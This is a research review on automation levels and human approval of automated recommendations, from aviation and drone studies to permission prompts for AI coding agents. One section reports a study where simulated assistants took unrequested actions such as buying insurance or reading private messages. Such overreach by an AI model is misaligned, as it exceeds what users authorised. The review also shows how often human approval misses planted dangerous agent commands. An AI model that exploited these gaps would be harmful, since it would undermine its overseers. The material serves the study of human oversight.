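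Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to discover it. Students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. A clinic that logs how long the manager spends on each draft rota might therefore learn from the variation. If she takes four minutes over every rota, including the ones with an obvious gap on Saturday night, she probably isn't taking in what she reads.

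We can use these results to estimate how accurate an aid has to be before it improves people's diagnoses. When the aids were right, students diagnosed almost 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for students working by hand. When the aids were wrong, 57% of students avoided the error, while 93% of the unaided students got the same fault right. So an aid added about 9 percentage points when it was right and cost about 36 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of diagnoses it gets right, it breaks even when

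9*p* = 36(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.8. An aid that is right less than 80% of the time would make diagnoses worse overall. This assumes that people check a poor aid no more carefully than these students checked one that had just been right 18 times in a row, and they probably would check it more carefully.

In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), participants looked for aircraft on course to come too close to each other, with advice that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Loft fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one has enough. Advice can influence how people weigh what they see, or it can count directly as evidence for the recommended answer. The 75% aid mostly influenced how participants weighed what they saw. Participants counted the 95% aid's advice directly as evidence, and those who did so more also tended to trust the aid more.

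Both aids had the same formal authority, since the participant made every decision, but in practice the better aid had more influence on the outcome. The same could happen at a clinic whose software performs well for a year. By the time the clinic considers automatic publication, the manager may rely so heavily on the software's proposals that removing the approval step changes little. The switch would then add less risk than it seems to, but only because the manager's approval had already become a weaker safeguard.

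The capsule experiment found no extra harm from recommending an action as well as diagnosing the fault, but two other experiments did. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had pilots fly a simulator through icing, a build-up of ice that can affect the wings or the tailplane. Some pilots had a status display that showed which kind of icing they had, while others had a command display that showed how to respond. Both displays helped when they were right. When a display was wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, especially if it was a command display, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that there was a problem. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

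Manzey and colleagues summarise a study by Rovira and colleagues (2007) that found a similar pattern in a military command task. Wrong advice reduced decision accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best option.

The results probably differ because the aids left people different amounts of thinking to do. In the capsule, the diagnosis practically determined the repair, so a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have gone wrong even without a list of repairs. When the same facts allow several actions, the person has to think about them before choosing, and may notice a mistake in the process. Writing a rota is closer to this second case. A manager given a finished draft has less reason to check it. If the software only marked the thinly staffed shifts, she would have to work out a solution herself, and might realise while doing so that a nurse it had counted as available was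 on leave.

### When the person has to take over

Automation can also stop working altogether. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that Wickens and Kessel showed that operators who are no longer controlling a system react more slowly and less accurately when something goes wrong. These operators are "out of the loop", partly because they have lost awareness of the current situation and partly because they have lost skill.

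In the last block of the capsule experiment, all students worked without an aid and had to keep the oxygen level in range by hand during repairs. Students who had used the diagnosing or recommending aid did this better than in the first block, as one would expect after more practice, while those who had used the acting aid did slightly worse. The difference reached significance in a comparison that pooled the other two groups, but Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak.

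This result matters for the meta-analysis because the −.90 for manual performance rests on only two experiments, as the other four in that group didn't measure it. One of the two was this capsule experiment, where the harm appeared only with the aid that acted. The other used the same simulation but compared a diagnosing aid with an acting one, so it can't show whether the harm begins with recommending or with acting. If anything, the evidence on lost manual performance suggests a boundary between recommending an action and carrying it out. It doesn't support one between analysing and recommending.

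However, even the acting aid in the capsule waited for approval, which puts it at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same level as the recommendation stage. The aid that did no harm was at level 4, where the person reads the advice and then does the work. So a recommendation stage can preserve or erode manual skill, depending on whether people carry out the recommendations themselves or click to accept them.

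All three aids diagnosed faults, yet all three groups of students were faster at diagnosing by hand at the end than at the beginning, presumably because checking the aids' diagnoses had given them practice. The acting group got worse only at controlling the system, which the aid had done without them.

For the rota software, carrying out the decision means publishing a document, which nobody needs to practise. The skill at risk is composing a rota. Checking drafts carefully would preserve some of that skill, but the ability to choose can deteriorate too. Manzey and colleagues report that Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a planning task and found that people took longer to decide by themselves after using automated decision support. The loss was greatest with a system that proposed a decision and carried it out with the person's consent.

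The largest recent experiment compares a system that points out problems with one that solves them. Griffiths and colleagues asked 204 students to manage simulated air traffic over three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the students had to judge which needed to be moved. For the other half, the automation found the real conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 conflicts and missed the same 6.

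Students with the highlighting version resolved the missed conflicts faster than those whose system acted automatically. They had been judging pairs of aircraft, while the others had mainly been accepting aircraft into their sector and handing them on. The experiment had no version that recommended a solution and waited, so it doesn't show whether recommendations alone would also have slowed students down compared with highlighting.

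Griffiths and colleagues also asked students every three minutes about their trust, fatigue and workload. With either version, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their fatigue or workload was higher than usual for them, and more when their trust was higher than usual. In an earlier experiment by the same team, increased trust was associated with slower reactions. A rise in the manager's trust rating is therefore not a reliable sign that she has stopped paying attention, and a clinic might learn more by asking how tired she is.

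### Approval, veto and acting first

In the capsule experiment, the acting aid's diagnoses were no better than the other aids', but students accepted them about seven and a half seconds sooner. For the most complex faults, a full check required trying an action on the system, and students with the acting aid tended to skip that step. They had an incentive to be quick, because the repair began as soon as they approved.

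A veto removes this incentive. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a similar simulation, which compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. Operators with the veto aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better after the automation failed completely. The aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so operators couldn't speed up a repair by approving it and could use the wait to check. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret. The meta-analysis includes two 2002 reports from this team. Later manual performance was worse with more automation in one report and better in the other.

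Still, the mechanism is plausible and useful. If the clinic's software publishes the schedule at noon on Wednesday whatever the manager does, she gains nothing by finishing her review on Monday morning. But if it publishes as soon as she approves, and the nurses are asking for their shifts, she has a reason to approve quickly. A clinic could require approval and still remove that pressure by fixing the publication time and letting her approve at any point before it. This would also prevent an unreviewed schedule from being published while she is on holiday, which a veto does not.

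A veto does little good if the operator has too little time or poor information. In the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues blame automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. But operators with 15 seconds and an incorrect display could have made the same mistake without that bias.

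The most direct comparisons between approval and veto come from experiments in which one person supervises several drones, and their results conflict. Ruff and colleagues (2002) found that people controlling up to four drones performed best and understood the situation best when the automation needed their consent. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a follow-up study in 2004 found no such difference.

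Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences on a tight timetable. They compared four kinds of help, with three people using each:

- a table of the schedule
- a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended moving a target's deadline
- a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the person up to 30 seconds to veto

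In quiet sessions, the kind of help made no detectable difference. In busy sessions, people with recommendations scored worst, and the other three groups scored about the same. The recommendations drew attention to bottlenecks that might occur 10 or 15 minutes later, and people spent so much effort asking for new deadlines that they neglected what was happening at the time. Each recommendation was also based on only one conflict, so following it could create another.

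Handling the recommendations was itself a burden, and the people whose system fired automatically did better. This is awkward for a staged rollout, because people usually assume that a recommendation stage is the cautious choice and that performance can only suffer when the human steps back. A clinic or dispatch centre that judges its software by how well people perform with its recommendations could reject software that would have worked well by itself. However, each group had only three people, so one confused participant could account for much of the difference.

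The same experiment doesn't clearly show that people with a veto become complacent, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that they do. Headquarters occasionally cancelled a target by text message, and the drones sometimes destroyed it anyway. This happened more often with automatic firing than with the timeline or the recommendations, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias. But it also happened more often with the plain table, whose users fired every weapon themselves and had no automatic decision to defer to. There were only eight such errors, and the four groups did not differ significantly. Seven of the eight came in busy sessions, so overload explains the pattern at least as well as automation bias does.

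Asking for consent doesn't prevent the problem. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) in which armed drones proposed plans and the operator accepted or rejected them. The proposals were usually right, and operators came to accept them automatically. With more automation, they destroyed more things that were not targets.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) tested the same 41 people under four arrangements. Four simulated drones photographed soldiers, and the participant had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. The drones offered no label, suggested one, filled one in for the participant to confirm, or applied one that the participant could change. People performed better and reported less workload when the drones filled in or applied the label. The researchers call the last arrangement a veto,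 but it is effectively the automatic stage, because the drone acted without a waiting period and then told the person.

The suggested label and the filled-in label differed only in whether the participant had to select the answer from a menu. The advantage of confirming therefore came from saving a little work on each of many decisions, which matters more to a dispatcher than to someone who approves one rota a week. The analysis also excluded six people whose trust ratings, or tendency to take their own pictures, were far from average, although their behavior is relevant to a study of trust.

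Pilots also have trouble when automation asks for their consent. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that they often could not detect conflicts in what the automation proposed, and so could not make an informed decision about it. In the published version, Olson and Sarter distinguish between air traffic control instructions that contained incompatible goals and sensible instructions that the automation carried out badly. Pilots were especially poor at detecting the second kind, and they did worse under time pressure. The manager may face a similar difficulty. She can easily see whether a draft has enough nurses each night, but it is harder to see that the software met that target by moving someone's training day.

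Once a system acts without approval, the person also has to decide when to intervene. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, examines this problem in a proposed form of air traffic control where aircraft would choose more of their own paths and the controller would handle exceptions. A controller who steps in early may disrupt flights that would have resolved the problem themselves, and can't easily prove that the intervention was needed, while one who waits for clear evidence has to take over a worse situation with less time. The manager doesn't have this problem at the recommendation stage, because every rota comes to her for a decision. At the automatic stage, she has to judge on Tuesday whether to override an understaffed Saturday shift, knowing that somebody may volunteer to fill it and that her options will be worse by Friday.

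### Students and experts

Most of these findings come from students who learned a task in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such findings shouldn't guide the design of complex workplaces. Only 4 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those 4 gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two.

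Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation had no effect on the operators' performance or workload. It greatly improved their situation awareness, which the lumberjack effect predicts should decline.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels of automation are a useful idea at all. An FAA working group found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed ladder of levels and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations that don't form a ladder. At a workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who accepts that the experimental results conflict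 but thinks researchers should refine the levels instead of abandoning them. Kaber considers the levels handy and the best guidance researchers can currently offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement is a bad reason to keep it.

Their criticism is a strong argument against predicting a design's effects from its position on a scale, but it offers weaker reassurance about the drawbacks of automation. Of the five experiments they discuss, only the one with air traffic controllers measured how people managed after the automation broke down. It found no effect, but a single null result can't rule out a loss of skill among experts. Their comparison also reports only that performance in the icing experiment improved while the automation worked. It omits that trained pilots did worse with wrong advice than with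 no aid. The pilots who missed conflicts while giving their consent were also experts.

The airlines' complaint also matters less for a system that does one job. A cockpit has many automatic features that interact, while the rota software either waits for approval or doesn't. It is harder to say whether years of approving drafts would leave the manager unable to write a rota, because these experiments lasted hours. The clinic could find out by asking her to write one by hand every few months, before she sees the software's draft, and comparing the two.

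## Whether people catch errors when they must approve each recommendation

An approval step lets people stop every wrong recommendation, but they often approve wrong ones anyway. In the largest recent test, about six in seven people approved a clearly dangerous action. Researchers have tried several ways to get people to review recommendations more carefully, with mixed results.

### Four steps to a refusal

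Suppose the rota software puts a nurse on Saturday night, although the nurse has told the manager that she will be away. To catch the error, the manager has to notice that the shift needs checking, find information about the nurse outside the draft, compare the two, and then reject or change the draft. If the manager fails at any step, the rota is approved with the error in it. A manager who completes each step 90% of the time, given that she has completed the previous ones, catches 0.9⁴ of the errors, or 66%. At 80% per step, she catches only 41%. To catch 80% of the errors, she would need to succeed almost 95% of the time at every step.

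Noticing errors in a draft takes attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that people become complacent about automation mainly when they have to attend to other tasks at the same time. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. The manager is busy running a ward, so a draft that is nearly always right seems less urgent to her than a ringing phone. She is right about that on most days, which makes it hard to break the habit of neglecting the draft.

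Software developers describe the same habit. Many of them now work with AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask permission before they run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and other software practitioners, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Time pressure also affected how closely people looked. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

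Even a manager who notices the Saturday shift may have nothing useful to check it against. If nobody entered the nurse's request in the leave calendar, the draft will match the calendar, because the software used the same calendar. Checking a draft against the software's inputs can reveal a mistake in how the software used them, but not a mistake in the inputs. To catch that, the manager needs information the software doesn't have, such as what the nurse told her in the corridor. A deputy who covers for her and knows only what is in the calendar would approve the same rota even after checking it carefully.

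Approval prompts can also leave out information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the request, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves everything in the script.

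People are more willing to check a recommendation when checking takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. The rota software could make leave conflicts very easy to spot by printing each nurse's leave dates beside her shifts. Checking whether three months of weekend shifts are fair takes nearly as long as allocating them, so an explanation of the software's reasoning probably won't help much there. People can also open the right readings without taking them in, as the space capsule experiment showed.

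People can fail to reject a wrong recommendation even when they have already worked out the right answer. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing an AI suggestion. On questions where the suggestion was wrong, participants' first answers were right 203 times, and they abandoned 94 of those answers (46%).

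Participants had reason to defer to the AI, which was right 78% of the time, while they were right only 65% of the time. But they deferred on the wrong occasions. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their wrong answer 58% of the time. Their final answers were right 68% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the AI on every question. Requiring a person's approval doesn't add much if that person can't tell when to overrule the AI.

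Refusing also creates work. If the manager can only approve or reject a whole rota, she may have to write the other forty shifts herself because she objects to one. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting the whole approach. For the rota, a button could remove one nurse from one shift and have the software fill the gap.

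### One dangerous command

The largest of these tests appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic is an AI company, and Claude Code is its programming assistant, which can ask for permission before running commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage.

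Just 143 testers refused, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general figure. Anthropic was evaluating its own replacement for the prompts, an automated check that has since become the default, so it stood to benefit from a low score for human reviewers. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and may have guessed correctly that nothing there could do much harm. Of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The catch rate on people's own machines is probably higher than 13.6%, but the study can't show by how much.

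The decline during a session looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they receive it. It may also reflect which people reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who click quickly get there sooner and may have been less careful from the start. Planting several commands in each session would separate these explanations, but a tester who spotted the first would then watch for the rest.

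People also added little to the automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. They refused 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. They were therefore less likely to catch the errors for which a reviewer is most useful, perhaps because the commands the check missed looked more harmless.

### When errors are rare

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors will approve about 17 of the 20. Tom, the more careful of the two managers described earlier, catches 80% and would approve 4. Reviewers so tired that they catch only 5% would approve 19, stopping one error in 1,000 reviews.

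More careful checking takes longer, but it can stop about as many errors per hour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a ten-second glance catches 13.6% of errors while a one-minute check catches 80%. Glancing at every recommendation takes 2.8 hours and stops 2.7 errors on average. Checking them all properly takes 16.7 hours and stops 16. Both methods take about an hour per error stopped. If stopping an error is worth more than that hour, the proper check is better because it stops more errors. If it is worth less, neither method is worthwhile.

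Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. A warning sign, such as an unfamiliar name on a night shift, might appear in half of all wrong rotas and 5% of right ones. If 20 of 1,000 rotas were wrong, it would appear in 10 wrong ones and 49 right ones, and a manager who investigated all 59 would find nothing wrong five times out of six. If 400 were wrong, it would appear in 200 wrong rotas and 30 right ones, and her suspicion would be justified 87% of the time. She is equally perceptive in both cases, but in the first she learns that checking usually finds nothing.

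Her impatience may still be a mistake. If a suspicious rota has a 17% chance of being wrong, rejecting it does less harm on average than approving it whenever a wrong rota does at least five times as much harm as a needless rejection. It is easy to argue that an understaffed Saturday night does that much harm. But the manager experiences individual cases rather than an average: 49 false alarms that each took up part of her morning, and 10 errors whose consequences she never saw because she stopped them.

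Better software goes longer between errors, so an approval step that worked well in the first months of a recommendation stage could become less effective as the software improves. This could happen just as the clinic starts to treat the lack of complaints as a reason to switch to automatic publication.

### Judging before seeing the advice

People might catch more errors if they had to think before seeing a recommendation. *Cognitive forcing functions* are interventions that interrupt quick decisions and make people reason about them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, with an explanation. Others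 had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped, but participants who used them still did much worse on these questions than people without an AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a pause. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations adds more than eight hours to the review.

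The last row of the table shows another drawback. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but hardly changed it overall, so people must have lost some accuracy when the AI was right. The published averages imply that accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters a great deal for a reliable system. In 1,000 recommendations with 20 errors, forcing would produce about 4 more right decisions on the wrong recommendations and about 49 fewer on the right ones. It would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation did around 13 times as much harm as deciding wrongly after a right one.

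Later trials are less encouraging. In the meal-planning experiment by Chen and colleagues, all participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they still gave up nearly half of their right answers when the AI disagreed. No group saw the advice immediately, so answering first may have helped somewhat. Ashktorab and colleagues tried three forcing designs with 34 people who used a language model to help answer employees' questions. The designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from facts the model had made up. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

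Psychologists call that enjoyment *need for cognition*, and the nutrition experiment also measured it. On the complete task, which included choosing the substitute, forcing significantly helped only people with more of it. But forcing helped both groups about equally in picking the right ingredient, so it would be premature to reserve the approval job for people with a high need for cognition.

People might resent having to judge before they see a recommendation, but they don't always. In the nutrition experiment, participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment in which 122 people, mostly students, chose among job applicants in five rounds. Participants who chose before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with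 their decisions than those who saw it first or had no ranking, and their confidence in their own ability at the task grew faster. They did not choose better applicants, but the experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement because almost everybody chose well by the fourth round. The ranking was also always reliable, so the experiment could not test whether choosing first helps people catch errors.

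The main objection for the clinic is time, because a manager who writes her own rota before opening the draft does all the work that the software was supposed to save. She could instead do this one week in four, chosen at random on Monday morning. If she caught 80% of errors in those weeks and 13.6% in the others, she would catch about 30% overall. That is poor protection, but it would keep her in practice, like the occasional handwritten rota suggested earlier.

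### Reviewing plans and answering questions

People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents.

Neither number measures how often people catch errors, and a developer may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind. The gap between the two figures still suggests that people engage with plans in a way they don't with prompts, perhaps because plans arrive less often, describe a purpose that users can compare with their own, and come before the assistant has done the work, when changes take little effort.

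A weekly rota is a plan in this sense, since one approval covers the whole week. A dispatch system that asks for approval of every ambulance is closer to the individual prompts, and might do better to propose an hour's coverage at a time where the work allows it. But bundling can hide errors, because a controller who thinks the overall coverage looks sensible may approve the whole bundle, including any mistakes, without checking each vehicle.

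Designers can also ask people questions about a plan before they approve it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

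People who identified assumptions overlooked the fewest planted errors, and those who imagined a failed step overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. The question about a failed step may therefore have been useless or even harmful, although users thought it was the more helpful of the two. Answering the questions did not make the tasks feel noticeably more demanding.

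Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions is the most effective approach, but their statistical model seems to contradict this. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it gives the assumptions group less than half the odds of an accurate verdict compared with the group that had no questions. The analysts may have accidentally coded accurate verdicts as inaccurate ones. That would explain why the model reverses the order of all four groups, and why it makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the ones without, although people did worse on the tasks with errors. If so, the model would support the assumptions question more strongly than the simpler comparison does. Until somebody checks the coding, the experiment is weak evidence for using such questions.

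Chen and colleagues also tested AI-generated questions meant to make people reflect on the AI's suggestions. Accuracy did not improve significantly, but only 18 people received the questions, too few to detect a modest benefit.

### Asking less often

If people stop reading prompts because they get too many, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares research proposals with commercial AI agents and finds that the commercial products rely heavily on asking the user, which creates a high risk of fatigue. Often the only alternative these products offer is an automated reviewer that the user can't control.

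*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approving every action with two ways of asking users for approval less often. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including travel bookings and email. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had requested, and seven went beyond it, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group first told the assistant whether to go ahead, ask, or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

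| | Asked about everything | AI filter | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Neither method improved the catch rate, and the rules made it worse. After adjustment, the blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The rules didn't reliably save time either, because setting them took time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. The groups may also have differed from the start, since Yan recruited some extra participants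 directly into the group with rules instead of assigning them at random.

The AI filter removed eight prompts without hiding any unrequested actions, so seven of the ten remaining prompts deserved a refusal. Surprisingly, people didn't refuse more, which suggests that the rarity of errors wasn't the main problem. One reason is that the experiment counted every unrequested action as an error, but participants didn't. Among the 34 people who were asked about everything, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had requested the call. Those who wanted the call didn't miss an error by approving it. Only 7 let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

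Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire people much, so the experiment is a poor test of whether filtering helps someone who would otherwise face hundreds. People who saw every prompt blocked 60%, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The higher rate might be due to the share of actions that were unrequested (7 of 18), the plain language of the prompts, or the different participants, but it suggests that very low catch rates aren't inevitable.

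When a filter chooses which recommendations need approval, people can catch errors only in the ones it selects. If the rota software sent the manager only the weeks in which it had low confidence, she would have more time for each of them, but she would never see the weeks in which it was confidently wrong. She could still review a random sample of the confident weeks to at least estimate how often this happens.

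### Planting errors on purpose

A clinic could also make errors less rare by seeding them, which means deliberately inserting wrong recommendations, with a safeguard so that nothing happens if a person approves one. Airport security software does the same by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. Anthropic's dangerous commands and the mistakes in Ghosh's plans were also seeded errors.

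Seeding known errors lets the clinic measure the manager's catch rate, which real errors rarely allow because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. If she catches 16 out of 20 seeded errors, her catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. A dispatch centre that handles hundreds of decisions a day could seed 100 errors within weeks, but a clinic with one rota a week would have to rely on the practice rotas suggested earlier.

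Seeding might also keep people alert. To raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 10%, somebody would have to add 89 seeded errors to every 1,000 real recommendations. An unfamiliar name on a night shift would then indicate an error slightly more than half the time, instead of one time in six. Most of the errors the manager found would be seeded, because the number of real errors would stay the same. She would have a reason to keep investigating, but she would have to review 9% more rotas.

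It isn't clear whether planting errors makes people more vigilant when they approve recommendations. Anthropic showed each tester a single dangerous command, and Ghosh's participants encountered three errors in about an hour, but both studies planted the errors to measure vigilance and didn't test whether planting them improves it. Reviewers would probably need to learn straight away when they have approved a planted error, since an error they never hear about can't change what they expect.

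Seeded errors also have to resemble the errors that matter. A rota with nobody on Saturday night is easy to plant and easy to catch, and a manager could catch every such rota while approving every one that is wrong because a leave request is missing. The clinic could reduce this risk by basing its seeded errors on past failures, starting with those the nurses discovered before the manager did.

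## How to test gradual against immediate automation

Comparing recommending software with acting software doesn't show what happens when someone moves from one to the other. Suppose managers with recommending software catch 60% of wrong rotas, and managers with acting software catch 40%. A manager who approves rotas for six months before the software starts publishing them might keep catching 60%, because she has learned where the mistakes tend to be. She might drop to 40% as soon as her approval is no longer required. She might even drop to 30%, if she has stopped checking after six months of good drafts. The 20-point gap is consistent with all three outcomes, and taken alone it is a reason never to switch.

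Most experiments on the subject compare fixed levels of automation. For example, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) studies AI agents that reply to other people on a user's behalf. It compares an agent that always asks before sending, one that asks when it detects sensitive information, and one that never asks. Other experiments put each participant through several levels, but the researchers usually vary the order to cancel out its effects, which are what a test of a staged rollout needs to measure.

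### The closest tests

Few studies directly test gradual against immediate automation, and perhaps none has run a complete test, though several experiments do part of one. In a complete test, one group would start by approving a system's actions and later supervise the system as it acts on its own. A second group would have automatic action from the start. Researchers would then count the errors each group missed.

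The closest existing experiment to such a test is the last one in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020). In this online experiment, 818 people predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, with the help of a statistical model. For the first ten students, half the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, much as users do at the automatic stage. The others could adjust the forecasts, either by up to 10 percentiles or as much as they liked. Everyone then learned how far off the forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more students. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to leave everything to the model, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it. The difference was 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 23 points.

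Having some control at first therefore made people more willing to give it up later. It may also have helped them judge the model more accurately. At the end, participants who had started with no control believed their own forecasts were more accurate than the model's, while those who had started with some control thought the two were about equal. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who relied on the model's were off by 18.2. Both groups probably overrated their own forecasts, but the group that started without control overrated them more.

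People used the model less than they should have, so in this experiment any increase in their willingness to use it was an improvement. Just as many people might have become willing to use a worse model. Every forecast was also wrong by some amount, so there were no distinct errors to catch. In every group, the most popular choice for the second round was to keep the right to adjust the forecasts. A later replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, partly confirmed that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they control how its predictions are used in the decision.

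Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, isolated the effect of order more cleanly. About 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up, while also matching package codes. An aid that was 86% reliable flashed a message when a truck was full. Every student worked both with and without the aid before choosing whether to use it, so their total experience was the same. Those who started without it chose it more often (*p* = .04), the opposite of what Patton had predicted.

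A simple explanation for this is that the students may all have been inclined to stay with whatever they were doing. Those who began by hand had just been using the aid when they had to choose, so they only had to leave it on, while the others had to turn it back on. The aid also only alerted the students, who always dispatched the trucks themselves.

Patton reviews earlier findings that don't settle the matter. Moray and colleagues (2000) found that people were more confident in their own performance if they had first done a task by hand, which ought to make them use automation less. De Vries and colleagues (2003) found that people who had started with the automation had less trust in it relative to their self-confidence, which ought to make that group use it less.

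In Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, order made no difference at all. Their 24 participants steered a robot arm along a curve, and a controller mixed each person's movements with the robot's own:

command = *γ* × robot + (1 − *γ*) × person

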